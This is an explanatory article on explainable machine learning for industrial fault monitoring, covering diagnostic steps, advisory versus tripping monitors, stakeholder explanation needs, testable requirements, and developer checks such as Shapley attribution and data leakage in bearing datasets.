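# Explainability in safety-critical industrial monitoring: who needs explanations, and for which decisions

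## How machines are monitored for faults, and what an explanation adds

Fault monitoring uses sensors to detect, locate and forecast faults in a machine. The sensors measure quantities such as vibration, temperature, pressure and electric current, and software compares the readings with the machine's normal behaviour. The oldest approach to maintenance is to repair a machine after it breaks. Preventive maintenance replaces parts on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have worn out. Predictive maintenance relies on fault monitoring to measure and forecast each machine's condition, and schedules repairs accordingly.

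The approach works because many faults show signs before the machine fails. A defect can start below the surface of a bearing and grow for a long time before the machine stops working properly. The bearing manufacturer Schaeffler says in the trade magazine Pumps & Systems that ordinary pumps, fans and compressors give weeks or even months of warning. Other machines can fail within minutes.

Increasingly, a machine-learning model makes the comparison. A training procedure derives the model's rules from past data, so engineers do not write them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) count machine health monitoring among the successes of machine learning, but concede in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) that it is difficult to explain why a learned function behaves as it does. An explanation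 is information about why a model gave an output, in a form its recipient can use to make a decision. A monitoring system produces several outputs, and what an explanation must contain depends on which one the recipient is looking at.

### From a sensor reading to a repair date

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, motor-driven pumps draw river water to carry heat away from the main turbine. Sensors record each motor's vibration, current, winding temperature and bearing temperatures, and a differential temperature that usually rises when grass and debris foul the system. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes diagnostic models built on the plant's records from 2009 to 2020. Suppose one motor bearing there reads 100 °F (38 °C). *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*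 (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) divides what happens next into four steps of diagnosis, followed by prognosis.

**Anomaly detection** outputs an anomaly score, which measures how far current readings depart from normal behaviour but does not identify the cause. Walker and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to rebuild them. They trained it only on healthy data, so that it would rebuild healthy readings well and abnormal ones badly, and set the alarm threshold at the largest rebuilding error in that data. The autoencoder detected fouling with moderate success, but it missed every instance of a fault in the diffuser, the part of the pump that slows the water and raises its pressure. A low score therefore does not prove that a machine is sound. A simple high-temperature limit on the bearing would not catch the diffuser fault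 either. Healthy and fouled pumps each had two clusters of bearing temperatures, and the diffuser fault fell in the gap between them, at roughly 91 to 108 °F, so a reading of 100 °F is suspicious even though it is not unusually high.

**Fault detection** determines whether a machine has left its permitted operating condition or is only doing something unusual. Pashami and colleagues show that the answer can depend on the working conditions of the machines used for comparison. They compared engine temperatures in a heavy vehicle that had a misaligned cylinder with those in two healthy fleets working under different conditions. On a statistical distance where zero means identical, the faulty vehicle was 0.058 from one fleet and 0.002 from the other, so the fault barely showed in the second comparison. Even when fault detection is correct, it does not identify where the fault is.

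**Fault isolation** names the faulty component or the type of fault. An error at this step can send technicians to replace a healthy part while the failing one stays in service. According to *LiteInception* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic model for general-aviation aircraft, maintenance staff need to know which sensor gave the abnormal signal and when. At Salem, Walker and colleagues ran three models side by side and took a majority vote. In one test, two models correctly indicated a diffuser fault and outvoted the third, which indicated fouling. In another, a neural network correctly indicated fouling, but the other two models outvoted it. The four chosen test cases are too few to rank the models, but they show that agreement between models is weak evidence.

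**Fault identification** estimates how severe the fault is now, but not how fast the damage will grow. In *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate this task from detecting the onset of a fault. They simulated a coolant leak inside a reactor coolant pump, using leaks of up to 5 gallons a minute to test early detection. To test severity estimates, they extended the range to 50 gallons a minute, above which the simulator's own alarms go off. All their data came from the simulator because they had no experimental data on such leaks.

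**Prognosis** forecasts how a fault will grow. Its usual output is remaining useful life, which is how long a part is expected to keep working acceptably. A simpler version predicts only whether a failure will occur within a set period; Pashami and colleagues cite a three-month horizon for the air systems of city buses. Such forecasts are hard to check because the part has to reach the end of its life before anyone can tell whether they were right. They are also not enough to plan a repair. To repair a wind turbine, planners need a spare part, transport, a free crew and suitable weather, none of which are included in a model of the gearbox.

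Authors use different names for these steps. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey of 102 papers, Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) use "anomaly detection" for deciding whether a fault has occurred, which Pashami and colleagues call "fault detection". A specification is therefore clearer if it states the desired output instead of relying on the name of the step.

### Three positions a monitor can hold

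The same fault score can serve as a hint to a technician or cause a turbine to stop, depending on what else protects the machine. A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of harm. The standard example is an automatic trip, which shuts a machine down when a reading passes a limit. ISO/IEC (2024) classifies uses of AI by how closely they relate to safety functions, from usage level A1, the closest, to D, the most remote.

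An **advisory monitor** informs people while an independent system protects the machine. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes one for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Existing sensors show only the present concentration of gas. The model estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the cloud will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown still triggers when the gas reaches its flammable limit, whatever the model outputs. Flehmig and colleagues tested the model on data from an experimental channel, not on a ship. They place it at ISO/IEC's level D, which means it has no effect on the safety function. That seems to understate its effect, because ISO/IEC's example of level C, an indirect effect, is an AI technique that changes how often a safety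 system has to act, and the hydrogen forecast is meant to make the shutdown trigger less often.

Independent protection can also back up a system that controls a plant rather than only advising its operators. In *OperAItor* (2026), a language model runs a simulated chemical plant. It can change permitted targets and start equipment, but it cannot override the plant's protective logic.

Safe operation depends on a **relied-on monitor** being right, even though the monitor does not stop the machine. US nuclear plants must test many of their pumps every three months. Godbole and colleagues examine whether monitoring with machine learning could help to meet these requirements, in a study that does not set regulatory policy. If a plant tested a pump less often because a model reported it healthy, the safety argument would depend partly on the absence of an alarm. The nearest usage level is A2,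 which covers diagnosis inside a safety-related system without automated decisions. An advisory monitor can also become a relied-on one without anyone deciding that it should, for instance when staff stop making inspection rounds because the screen shows no alerts.

A **tripping monitor** shuts the machine down itself. Conventional machinery protection on large turbines already does this using fixed limits on vibration and shaft speed, and responds within seconds through hard-wired sensors. A learned model in the same role would be at level A1. According to *Bridging the gap between machinery protection and condition monitoring*, by the equipment maker Meggitt, the petroleum industry's machinery protection standard, API 670, allows protection and ordinary condition monitoring to share equipment provided that nothing impedes the protection system's alarms and trip outputs.

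The explanation needed depends on whether a monitor is advisory or relied on. An advisory monitor's explanation must help the person who receives an alert check it and decide what to do. Pashami and colleagues remark that predictive maintenance rarely needs explanations for normal readings, which is reasonable for an advisory monitor but wrong for a relied-on one, where the dangerous error is a missed fault. Engineers then also need reasons to trust the monitor when it raises no alarm, including which faults it can detect and whether today's operating conditions resemble its training data. The Salem autoencoder raised no alarm during any diffuser fault, so explanations attached only to alarms would not have revealed that it missed them.

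When a monitor trips a machine automatically, nobody has time to read an explanation before the machine stops. The explanation serves the engineers who approve the design beforehand and the investigators who reconstruct the event afterwards. ISO/IEC note that the reconstruction works only if the plant has recorded the model's inputs. Where a person can override the automatic action, a missing explanation can create danger. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who takes over from an autonomous car because they do not know there is black ice and cannot see why the car is driving so carefully. An explanation does not show that the monitor is reliable in any of the three positions. Showing that takes testing, which is why legal classes and engineering standards require much more than explanations.

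### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One of the two ways to get an explanation is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Examples are a short list of rules, a small decision tree, and a linear regression that multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. The model has to stay small, because a decision tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network. A linear regression also cannot represent a fault like the one at Salem, where the suspicious temperature lay between two normal ones.

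A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method, applied after an opaque model has given its output. It lets engineers keep the more complex model, but the explanation can be wrong as well as the model. Cummins and colleagues found post-hoc methods slightly more common than interpretable models in the 102 papers they reviewed. The most used was SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Researchers disagree about whether to explain opaque models when they could build interpretable ones. Pashami and colleagues see merit in both for maintenance and complain that honest comparisons are scarce.

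An explanation can also be local, covering one output such as an alert, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which readings generally matter most. An operator facing an alert needs a local explanation, while an engineer deciding whether to install the model also needs a global one.

Both kinds of explanation describe the model, and the model can be right for odd reasons. When two of the Salem models correctly indicated a diffuser fault, Walker and colleagues applied a post-hoc method called LIME, which varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple model to the results. Bearing temperature mattered most for one model. Differential temperature mattered most for the other, and it counted against a diffuser fault, but the remaining readings outweighed it. An engineer who took either explanation to describe what was wrong with the pump would have started the inspection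 in a different place.

### An invented pump, explained four ways

In this invented example, a pump supplies cooling water to a factory and has three sensors. In normal running, its vibration is 2.0 mm/s, its bearing temperature is 55 °C and its motor current is 100 A. A learned model turns the three readings into a fault score between 0 and 1. The baseline is 0.10, the average score over a period of normal running, and the model issues an alert at 0.50. One morning the readings are 5.0 mm/s, 70 °C and 103 A, and the score is 0.70.

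The monitor is advisory, and a separate hard-wired trip stops the pump if vibration reaches 9.0 mm/s. Nobody yet knows what is wrong. The score of 0.70 would mean a 70 per cent chance of a fault only if the model were well calibrated, that is, if there turned out to be a fault about seven of every ten times it gave that score.

Four forms of explanation are common, and each would tell the operator something different about the alert.

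| Form | What it gives | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each input's share of the output | Vibration added 0.40 to the baseline, bearing temperature 0.15 and motor current 0.05. |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to differ for another output | With vibration at 3.0 mm/s and the other readings unchanged, the score would have been 0.45, below the alert level. |
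| Rule | Conditions that lead to the output | If vibration is above 4.5 mm/s and the bearing is above 65 °C, the model issues an alert. |
| Similar past case | An earlier record that resembles this one | The readings are closest to those of a sister pump last March, when technicians found a worn bearing. |

A counterfactual describes a change in the readings that would lower the score, but it is easy to misread as advice. Damping the vibration at the sensor, for example, would lower the score without repairing the machine. Some counterfactuals are also physically impossible. Pashami and colleagues imagine a model of a car's fuel consumption whose explanation amounts to keeping the same speed with the engine off. A rule may be part of the model itself or only an approximation fitted to the model by a post-hoc method, and the recipient should know which. Past cases are the most natural form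 of explanation for a technician, but they are scarce for rare faults, where they would help most. Some faults at Salem occurred only once in the whole monitoring period.

Attribution is by far the most popular form of explanation, and it can narrow the search for a fault. Pashami and colleagues describe a workshop technician who learns that an abnormal engine temperature triggered the alarm and so checks the engine parts or the cooling system first. Yet they argue that attribution meets none of the needs they list for maintenance decisions, which are trust, judging severity and planning complex repairs. Their own example shows that this claim goes too far, and their position paper reports no trial comparing the forms. Attribution can still leave the choice of repair undecided. For the invented pump, a contribution of 0.40 from vibration is consistent with a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft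 or a loose mounting bolt, and each needs a different repair.

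## Which decisions people take, and what each needs explained

The control-room operator decides whether the pump can keep running for now. A maintenance engineer decides what to inspect or replace, and a manager decides whether the repair can wait for the next planned shutdown. All three start from the same fault score of 0.70, but an explanation that is sufficient for one decision may not help with the others. A specification should therefore list the decisions first, then state what must be explained for each.

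### Decisions before and after an alert

Most research on explanations aims either to win users' trust or to help data scientists debug their models. Pashami and colleagues doubt that these are the most important aims in maintenance, and propose four purposes of their own:

1. Identifying the fault, which in a machine with many interacting parts usually takes an expert as well as a model.
2. Understanding its consequences, such as damage to neighbouring parts and lost production.
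3. Planning the repair, and deciding how to run the machine until then.
4. Finding out why the fault occurred, so that engineers can change the design, the way people use the machine, or the position of the sensors.

The list is based on argument rather than a survey of users, but it is useful for checking a draft specification. For the pump, breaking the score down by sensor helps with the first purpose but hardly helps with the second.

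All four purposes arise once a fault exists. In a safety-critical plant, people also have to decide whether to put a monitor into service, so the list of roles should include developers and safety assessors. It should also include the people who pass explanations on to others. Nguyen, Phung and colleagues describe how this happens in predictive maintenance of mobile-phone base stations in *Holistic Explainability Requirements for End-to-End Machine Learning in IoT Cloud Systems*. The developers explain their model to the maintenance company, and the telecoms firm that owns the stations depends on that explanation indirectly. The list should include equipment suppliers too, because they may know of a quirk in the sensor data that accounts for a wrong prediction. At the pump, the manager will probably hear about the fault from the maintenance engineer, so the engineer needs an explanation they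 can pass on accurately.

The table below applies this to the invented pump. It assumes the factory has a standby pump that the operator can start within minutes. The times are illustrative.

| Role | Decision | Time available | Cost of each kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release the model, or improve it first | Weeks | A bad model misses faults or raises false alarms for years. Holding back a good one delays the warnings. |
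| Control-room operator | Keep the pump running, or switch to the standby | Minutes | Stopping a sound pump causes a needless changeover. Running a failing one risks a sudden loss of cooling. |
| Maintenance engineer | What to inspect, and what to repair | Hours to days | Replacing a healthy part wastes work and leaves the fault in place. Leaving a worn part lets the damage spread. |
| Manager | Pay for the repair now, or postpone it | Days to weeks | Repairing too early wastes money and production. Waiting too long risks a breakdown. |
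| Safety assessor | Accept the monitor for its intended use, restrict it or reject it | Months | Accepting an unsafe design leaves a hidden hazard. Rejecting a sound one deprives the plant of warnings. |
| Accident investigator | What caused the event, and what has to change | Months | Blaming the wrong cause lets the accident recur. Finding no cause leaves the plant with nothing to correct. |

Acting on a false alarm and missing a real fault are rarely equally serious. An operator with a standby pump can accept several needless changeovers to avoid one loss of cooling. Without a standby, stopping the pump also stops the cooling, so the operator has to be much surer of the fault.

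### What people ask for in interviews

Interviews in industry give some evidence of what each role wants, although most of it comes from neighbouring uses of machine learning. At the plastics manufacturer REHAU, researchers were planning an assistant that would use if-then rules to recommend machine settings. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, drew up seven questions to ask before anyone designed it. In shortened form, they are:

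1. How much explanation does each role want, and would people accept worse predictions to get it?
2. How much do people in the same role differ?
3. How many rules can the model have before it is too large?
4. How complicated can the conditions of a rule be?
5. Does anyone need to know why a rule's limits lie where they do?
6. How complicated can a rule's conclusion be?
7. What do people want to know about the model's training?

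Questions 1, 2 and 7 suit any model. The others are meant for rule-based models and need rewording for other models. For the pump, question 3 could become "How many sensor readings may one explanation include?"

After a pilot with the director responsible for factory automation, the researchers interviewed four people for about 45 minutes each: a process engineer who supervises production, the head of plant optimisation in another branch, and two people from the data department. According to these four, operators want two or three sentences of text, and only when they ask for them. Graphs and formulae are no use to operators, though team leaders can use graphs. Process engineers want to study the whole model, which for the planned use should have no more than 15 to 20 rules. Data scientists would accept an opaque model if it performed much better and passed rigorous statistical tests. None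 of the four thought that running the machines required an answer to question 5.

None of the four was an operator at the time, although two had started as one, so the findings about operators are second-hand and could be wrong. For example, the director in the pilot expected only data scientists to want to examine the whole model, but the later interviews showed that process engineers would too. The interviews also brought up a use that nobody had planned for, studying the model to find ways to improve the production process.

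The largest set of interviews comes from Siemens. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people, 21 of them Siemens employees, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The paper's text mentions 19 data scientists, but its table lists 11. Siemens' white paper on the same interviews, *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), also lists 11, and 19 is the number of interviewees from industrial automation. Only two of the 36 were service technicians, and one was a domain expert, meaning someone who knows the industrial process but not the algorithms. The study is therefore much better evidence about developers than about maintenance staff, and it seldom gives the number of people who held a view.

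Its most useful result for a specification is a list of what people need to know when they maintain a running AI system: what type of incident has occurred, how urgent it is, what they should do, what will happen if they do nothing, and how certain the output is. The interviewees were discussing the maintenance of AI systems rather than pumps, but an operator facing an alert could use every item.

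Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, compared what engineers in two roles at the chip manufacturer Infineon wanted to know about models that predict product properties, such as the thickness of a thin film, from sensor data. Engineers who run the process day to day wanted to know what was wrong, where to look, and whether the model accounted for recent maintenance or a change of product. Engineers who develop new processes asked how the model works, how certain its predictions are, and what would happen if they changed a setting.

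The contrast is plausible, but it rests on four interviews of about 15 minutes, two for each role. AI played little part in these engineers' daily work, so they were largely describing explanations they had never used. None asked for feature attribution, which Mević and Krivić take as a sign that current methods miss what practitioners need. But the published interview questions do not mention any particular form of explanation, and the engineers may not have thought of it.

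EXPLAIN, a European research project with 15 partners, worked on eight industrial uses of AI from 2022 to 2025. Domain experts analysed each use to find out what needed explaining, according to a press release from ITEA (2025), the project's parent research programme. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) divides the people involved into machine-learning engineers, domain experts and end users, and gives the example of a pulp mill. A vibration analyst who helps to develop the model may ask which readings led to a prediction. Feature attribution can answer that, and can show that one reading has far too much influence. A mill operator who receives a recommended action may ask why the model did not recommend a different one, which a counterfactual may help to explain. The paper proposes these pairings but does not report a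 trial of them.

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a 2026 survey of research on factory workers and adaptive systems, is more critical of attribution and concludes that operators can rarely act on it. Its example is a monitor that estimates workers' fatigue and identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. Neither the worker nor the shift planner can tell from the display what to do. This is consistent with the vibration analyst's case, because attribution helps people who already know what can make a reading change, while an operator also needs to know the consequence and the possible actions.

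### Role, experience and shared screens

All this evidence groups people by role, but the REHAU interviews suggest that one explanation per role may not be enough. All four interviewees said that experienced staff find some predictions obvious and need no explanation of them. Three added that newcomers often want more explanation, but that very experienced people may also want more when the model has found something they missed. Two thought that whether someone asks for an explanation at all depends more on attitude and motivation than on experience.

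Working conditions also matter. Operators in REHAU's furniture-trim plant seemed to want explanations much more often than those in its window plant, where one person may run several production lines. Heider and colleagues think the difference in work is a likely cause. However, each plant had only one production interviewee, so the contrast may reflect differences between those two people.

Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, gave a 31-question questionnaire to all 11 production planners in one company's team. The planned software would schedule production rather than detect faults. Six planners would not trust a schedule repaired after a late delivery unless the software gave additional information, and eight would not trust an ordinary daily plan without it. Nine wanted the explanation of how the software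 had searched for a plan to be no longer than a tooltip, while two wanted half a page. The least experienced planners gave similar answers, but experience did not explain the differences among the rest.

Eleven people are too few to settle the matter. The Infineon study cannot separate the two influences either, because its four engineers ranged from a school leaver to two holders of doctorates and had been at the company for between 1.5 and 25 years. Still, the evidence fits the view that a person's role determines what an explanation must contain, because the role fixes the decision, the time available and the consequences of error. On this view, experience and attitude affect how much of the explanation the person will read and how much background they need to understand it.

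That seems to favour explanations that adapt to each user. The process engineer at REHAU objected that this would make it much harder for team leaders and process engineers to help when an operator called them. Before starting on the machine, they would have to work out what the operator had seen on a screen that differed from their own and from the last operator's. This is one person's opinion, but any plant that works in shifts would have this problem, and it is worse in an emergency.

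A sensible compromise is to show everyone in a role the same short explanation and let them open the same further detail. A newcomer can then read more without changing what a colleague sees. One of the 11 planners suggested keeping a full description in a log without displaying it. In a safety-critical plant, an accident investigator could also use that log to establish what the operator was shown.

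### Who is missing from the interviews

Managers decide whether to pay for a repair, but very little of this evidence comes from managers who make that decision. At REHAU, the head of plant optimisation and a member of the data department said production managers want high-level dashboards, reasons for recurring errors, and figures on the system's overall performance. This is the closest the evidence comes to direct testimony, because the head of plant optimisation had risen as far as plant management.

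Decker and colleagues count 14 of their 36 interviewees as managers in a broad sense, but these people make or sell AI systems. They are sales staff, leaders of machine-learning teams, product and project managers for machine learning, and two chief technology officers. Siemens concludes that decision makers need to be better informed about explainable AI, but this conclusion does not specify what a designer should show them. Mević and Krivić interviewed no managers. Pashami and colleagues state that managers need the costs and savings set out clearly and that company lawyers need help judging liability, but they did not ask either group. The title *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* (2023) could mislead, because the manager in that paper is a person who monitors several AI systems for quality control.

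Colleagues can sometimes answer for people missing from a study. Before the production planners completed their questionnaire, data scientists predicted the planners' answers fairly well. The data scientists would have preferred statistical assurances themselves, but the planners had no experience reading those. The REHAU director's mistake about process engineers shows the risk of relying on such guesses. Safety staff are also scarce in these studies. The Siemens table lists three safety engineers and two certification engineers, and none of the studies reports interviewing an accident investigator.

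### Writing a requirement that an explanation can fail

For each role in the table above, the next table adds the role's question, a useful form of answer and a test. The manager's and investigator's rows are the least certain, so a plant should check them with the people in those roles.

| Role | Question | Useful form of answer | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned the fault, or something that merely accompanies it? | Patterns of attribution and error over many cases | The developer finds flaws that a colleague has planted in test models. |
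| Control-room operator | Can the pump keep running? | Two or three sentences with the abnormal readings and the margin before the trip | Operators choose the right action in time, for both real and false alerts. |
| Maintenance engineer | Where should I look first? | Trends, possible faults and similar past cases | The first inspection finds the fault more often than it does without the explanation. |
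| Manager | What do we risk by waiting? | Chance of failure by date, with costs and uncertainty | Managers state the risk correctly and can justify their choice in past cases. |
| Safety assessor | Which faults can the monitor miss, and what protects the plant then? | Tested limits, with the evidence for each | An independent assessor can trace every claim to a test result. |
| Accident investigator | What did the operator see, and what produced it? | Time-stamped inputs, model version and displayed text | An outsider can reproduce the score and the display from the record. |

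Going through a task step by step is one way to fill in the question column. Burgath and colleagues (2026), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, gave 13 people with technical backgrounds 12 descriptions of software in use. Beside each step, the participants typed any explanation they would need. Two coders then classified the needs independently, and the researchers used the coders' agreement to judge how clearly the participants had written. A plant can use the same check, treating a written need as too vague to test if two engineers understand it differently.

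Many published requirements are clear but cannot be used to judge whether an explanation is good enough. Faubel and colleagues list numbered requirements for a software platform, based on interviews with project partners and a workshop. The platform must support feature attribution and should track the fidelity of explanations, meaning how accurately they report what the model did. A tester can confirm that both functions exist, but the list does not set a minimum fidelity or name a decision that the explanation has to support. That is reasonable for a platform meant to serve mines, paper mills and electronics factories, but it means each plant has to add its own decisions and limits.

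For the pump, the operator's row could become this requirement:

> When the fault score reaches 0.50, the control-room display shall show the operator an explanation within five seconds, in no more than three sentences. The explanation shall include which reading raised the score most, with its current and normal values, whether the other readings are also abnormal, and how far the vibration is from the 9.0 mm/s at which the trip stops the pump. If a sensor has failed, or a reading lies outside the range of the training data, the display shall show a warning first.

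On the morning of the alert, the operator would read: "Vibration raised the score most and is 5.0 mm/s, normally 2.0. The bearing is also hot, at 70 °C instead of 55 °C. The trip will stop the pump at 9.0 mm/s." The bearing temperature matters because a loose vibration sensor could cause the high vibration reading by itself. Unlike the explanations at REHAU, this text appears without a request, because alerts should be rare and the operator has only minutes. The requirement does not prescribe SHAP or any other method, so the developers can use any method that gives a correct explanation in time.

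The acceptance test also needs numerical thresholds. Suppose 12 operators, including several newcomers, each judge 20 alerts. Engineers have already confirmed that 12 of the alerts come from faults that call for the standby pump and that 8 are false. That gives 144 decisions about real faults and 96 about false alerts. The explanation passes if operators decide within three minutes, switch to the standby in at least 137 of the 144 real cases (95 per cent), and keep the pump running in at least 72 of the 96 false ones (75 per cent). To show that the explanation helps, they must also do better than they do on similar alerts that show only the score.

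The limits are invented, and a plant would derive its own from the costs in the first table. It needs both limits, because operators could meet the first by switching pumps at every alert. The newcomers' results are worth checking separately, since a good average can hide a group that did not understand the text. Finding records of 12 real faults may be the hardest part, and the plant may have to use records from similar pumps or a simulator.

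Operators could pass this test even if the explanation misreports the model. If motor current had raised the score most, the sentence about vibration would be false, but switching to the standby might still be right. EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), a guidebook based on the project's eight uses, recommends judging the model's performance and the accuracy of its explanations separately. It also says that operators often do not distinguish between the two, so the developers have to test the explanations' accuracy themselves.

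## Developers: checking what the model has learned

Developers decide whether to release a fault model, and later whether to correct, retrain or withdraw it. They usually start from its score on test data, the records they kept out of training. A high score alone is weak evidence, because a model can score well by relying on something that merely coincided with the faults in those records. An explanation can reveal this before the model is used on a machine where the faults occur without it.

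### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers call a model's reliance on incidental cues the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, relied on the questioners' facial expressions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an image model that recognised horses mainly by a source tag printed on the photographs.

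Operating load can mislead a model much as the source tag can. Suppose the only fault records for the hypothetical pump come from a summer of high demand, when motor current was also high. A model could learn that high current means a fault. It would do well on test records from the same summer, then raise false alarms whenever the factory was busy. Attributions would show current dominating the score, which should make a pump engineer suspicious of a model meant to find worn bearings. A sensor quirk, such as electrical interference that affected only the faulty recordings, could cause the same problem.

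A model can also score well by learning the rule used to label its data. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretable model that monitored a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant and classified all 258 test records correctly. There is no accepted measure of wear for such a valve, so the researchers labelled a record anomalous whenever its overall vibration was 0.5 mm/s or less, and they also gave the model that vibration figure as an input. The model's explanations recovered the labelling rule. Without them, a developer might have taken the perfect score as evidence that the model could detect wear.

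Data leakage also affects much published research on bearings. It is a flaw in collecting or dividing data that lets a model pass the test without learning the task. Each bearing has its own vibration signature, so if recordings of one bearing are in both the training and the test data, the model can recognise the bearing and recall its label.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured the effect on recordings from Paderborn University. They trained a neural network on the raw vibration signal, then changed only the test data. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model scores a random recording with a fault above one without that fault, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The network reached 98.6 per cent on repeat recordings of the bearings it had trained on, and 54.3 per cent on bearings absent from its training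 data. The researchers also examined 18 papers from 2025. None reported keeping each bearing entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and all but one reported results above 97 per cent.

Vieira and colleagues trained such a network on a single bearing for each fault type and listed the 15 internal features that contributed most to its diagnosis of each fault. These features had similar values in every recording of the training bearings, even at other loads. Their values were often inconsistent in other bearings with the same faults, which showed that the network had largely learned to identify individual bearings.

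An attribution that identifies only the sensor can't show whether the model has learned to detect a fault or to recognize a particular bearing, because the vibration sensor picks up both signals. Developers should therefore split the data by machine or component first, then use explanations to look for any remaining shortcuts.

### Dividing the pump's score

Attribution usually starts with the Shapley value, the game-theory method behind SHAP. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Applied to a fault model, the method treats the readings as the game's participants and divides the difference between the score and the baseline among them.

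Suppose the developers have a second candidate model for the invented pump. It also gives the morning's readings a score of 0.70, but it ignores motor current. Let v(S) be the model's average score when the readings in a set S keep their values from that morning and values from normal running replace the rest. With V, T and C for vibration, temperature and current:

| Readings kept | None | V | T | C | VT | VC | TC | VTC |
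|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The Shapley value of reading i, out of n readings in the full set N, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the amount by which the score changes when reading i joins the set S, and |S| is the number of readings already there. The fraction weights each change so that the result equals the average over every order in which the readings could join. Three readings can join in six orders:

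| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds | Current adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, T, C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| V, C, T | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| T, V, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| T, C, V | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, V, T | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, T, V | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.20** | **0** |

The baseline and the shares add up to the score (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.70). Vibration alone raises the score by 0.30 and temperature alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.60. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.20 equally between them, so a developer who sees only the final shares cannot tell that a hot bearing raises this model's score much more when the pump is also vibrating.

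The exact calculation needs every combination of readings, which means 8 combinations for three readings and more than a million for 20. SHAP is a family of methods that make this manageable. One of them, KernelSHAP, tries a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the resulting scores. The model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly and efficiently, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Developers can also group the inputs so that there are fewer to combine.

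LIME also fits a weighted linear model to altered inputs, but it gives the most weight to inputs close to the case being explained. When this neighbourhood is narrow, the coefficients show how the score would respond to small changes. Suppose the pump model's score stopped rising once vibration passed 4 mm/s. At 5 mm/s, LIME could then give vibration a coefficient near zero, while vibration's Shapley value remained large. LIME's coefficients need not add up to the score, and they depend on the width of the neighbourhood and on random sampling. *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), a thesis on explanations in condition monitoring, includes two different LIME explanations of a single prediction for a gas-turbine plant. Developers should repeat a LIME explanation several times before acting on it. They also need separate tests to check whether either method represents the model accurately.

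### A network that missed the fault frequency

Siemens researchers Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) used attributions to choose between models that looked equally good. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, they trained three neural networks on Paderborn recordings of healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage, all running at 1,500 revolutions a minute. Each network found more than 99 per cent of the faults in the training data. They then tested the networks on bearings that had developed faults in accelerated life tests. The convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a signal, found 95.6 per cent of the faults. The recurrent network, which processes the signal in sequence, found 81.4 per cent, and the fully connected network found 63.9 per cent.

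Each recording contained 16,000 measurements, and a separate attribution for each one would be hard for an engineer to interpret. The researchers therefore converted the attributions into the envelope spectrum, which engineers already use to diagnose bearings. Each time a ball rolls over a crack in the outer ring, it makes a small impact. The shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions determine how many impacts occur each second, and the fault should appear in the spectrum as a peak at that frequency.

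The researchers measured how much of each network's attribution fell on the expected frequency and its multiples. Among training faults that showed the classic peaks, the convolutional network had the largest share, followed by the recurrent one. In one recording of a real fault, the convolutional network relied mainly on the peak at the expected frequency. The fully connected network missed that fault, and its attributions fell on unrelated peaks.

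The ranking by attribution matched the ranking on real faults, so a developer could have rejected the fully connected network before seeing any real faults. But with only three networks, a random ranking would match one time in six. The paper also does not report whether the healthy test recordings came from bearings used in training. The dataset has only six healthy bearings, so the networks may have recognised some of them.

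### From first review to monitoring after release

A developer can begin by reviewing the model as a whole. Averaging the size of each reading's SHAP values over many cases shows which readings the model relies on most. Separate averages for normal running and for each type of fault are best, since a rare fault barely affects an overall average. A partial dependence plot also shows the direction of a reading's effect, by plotting the model's average output as that reading varies across its range.

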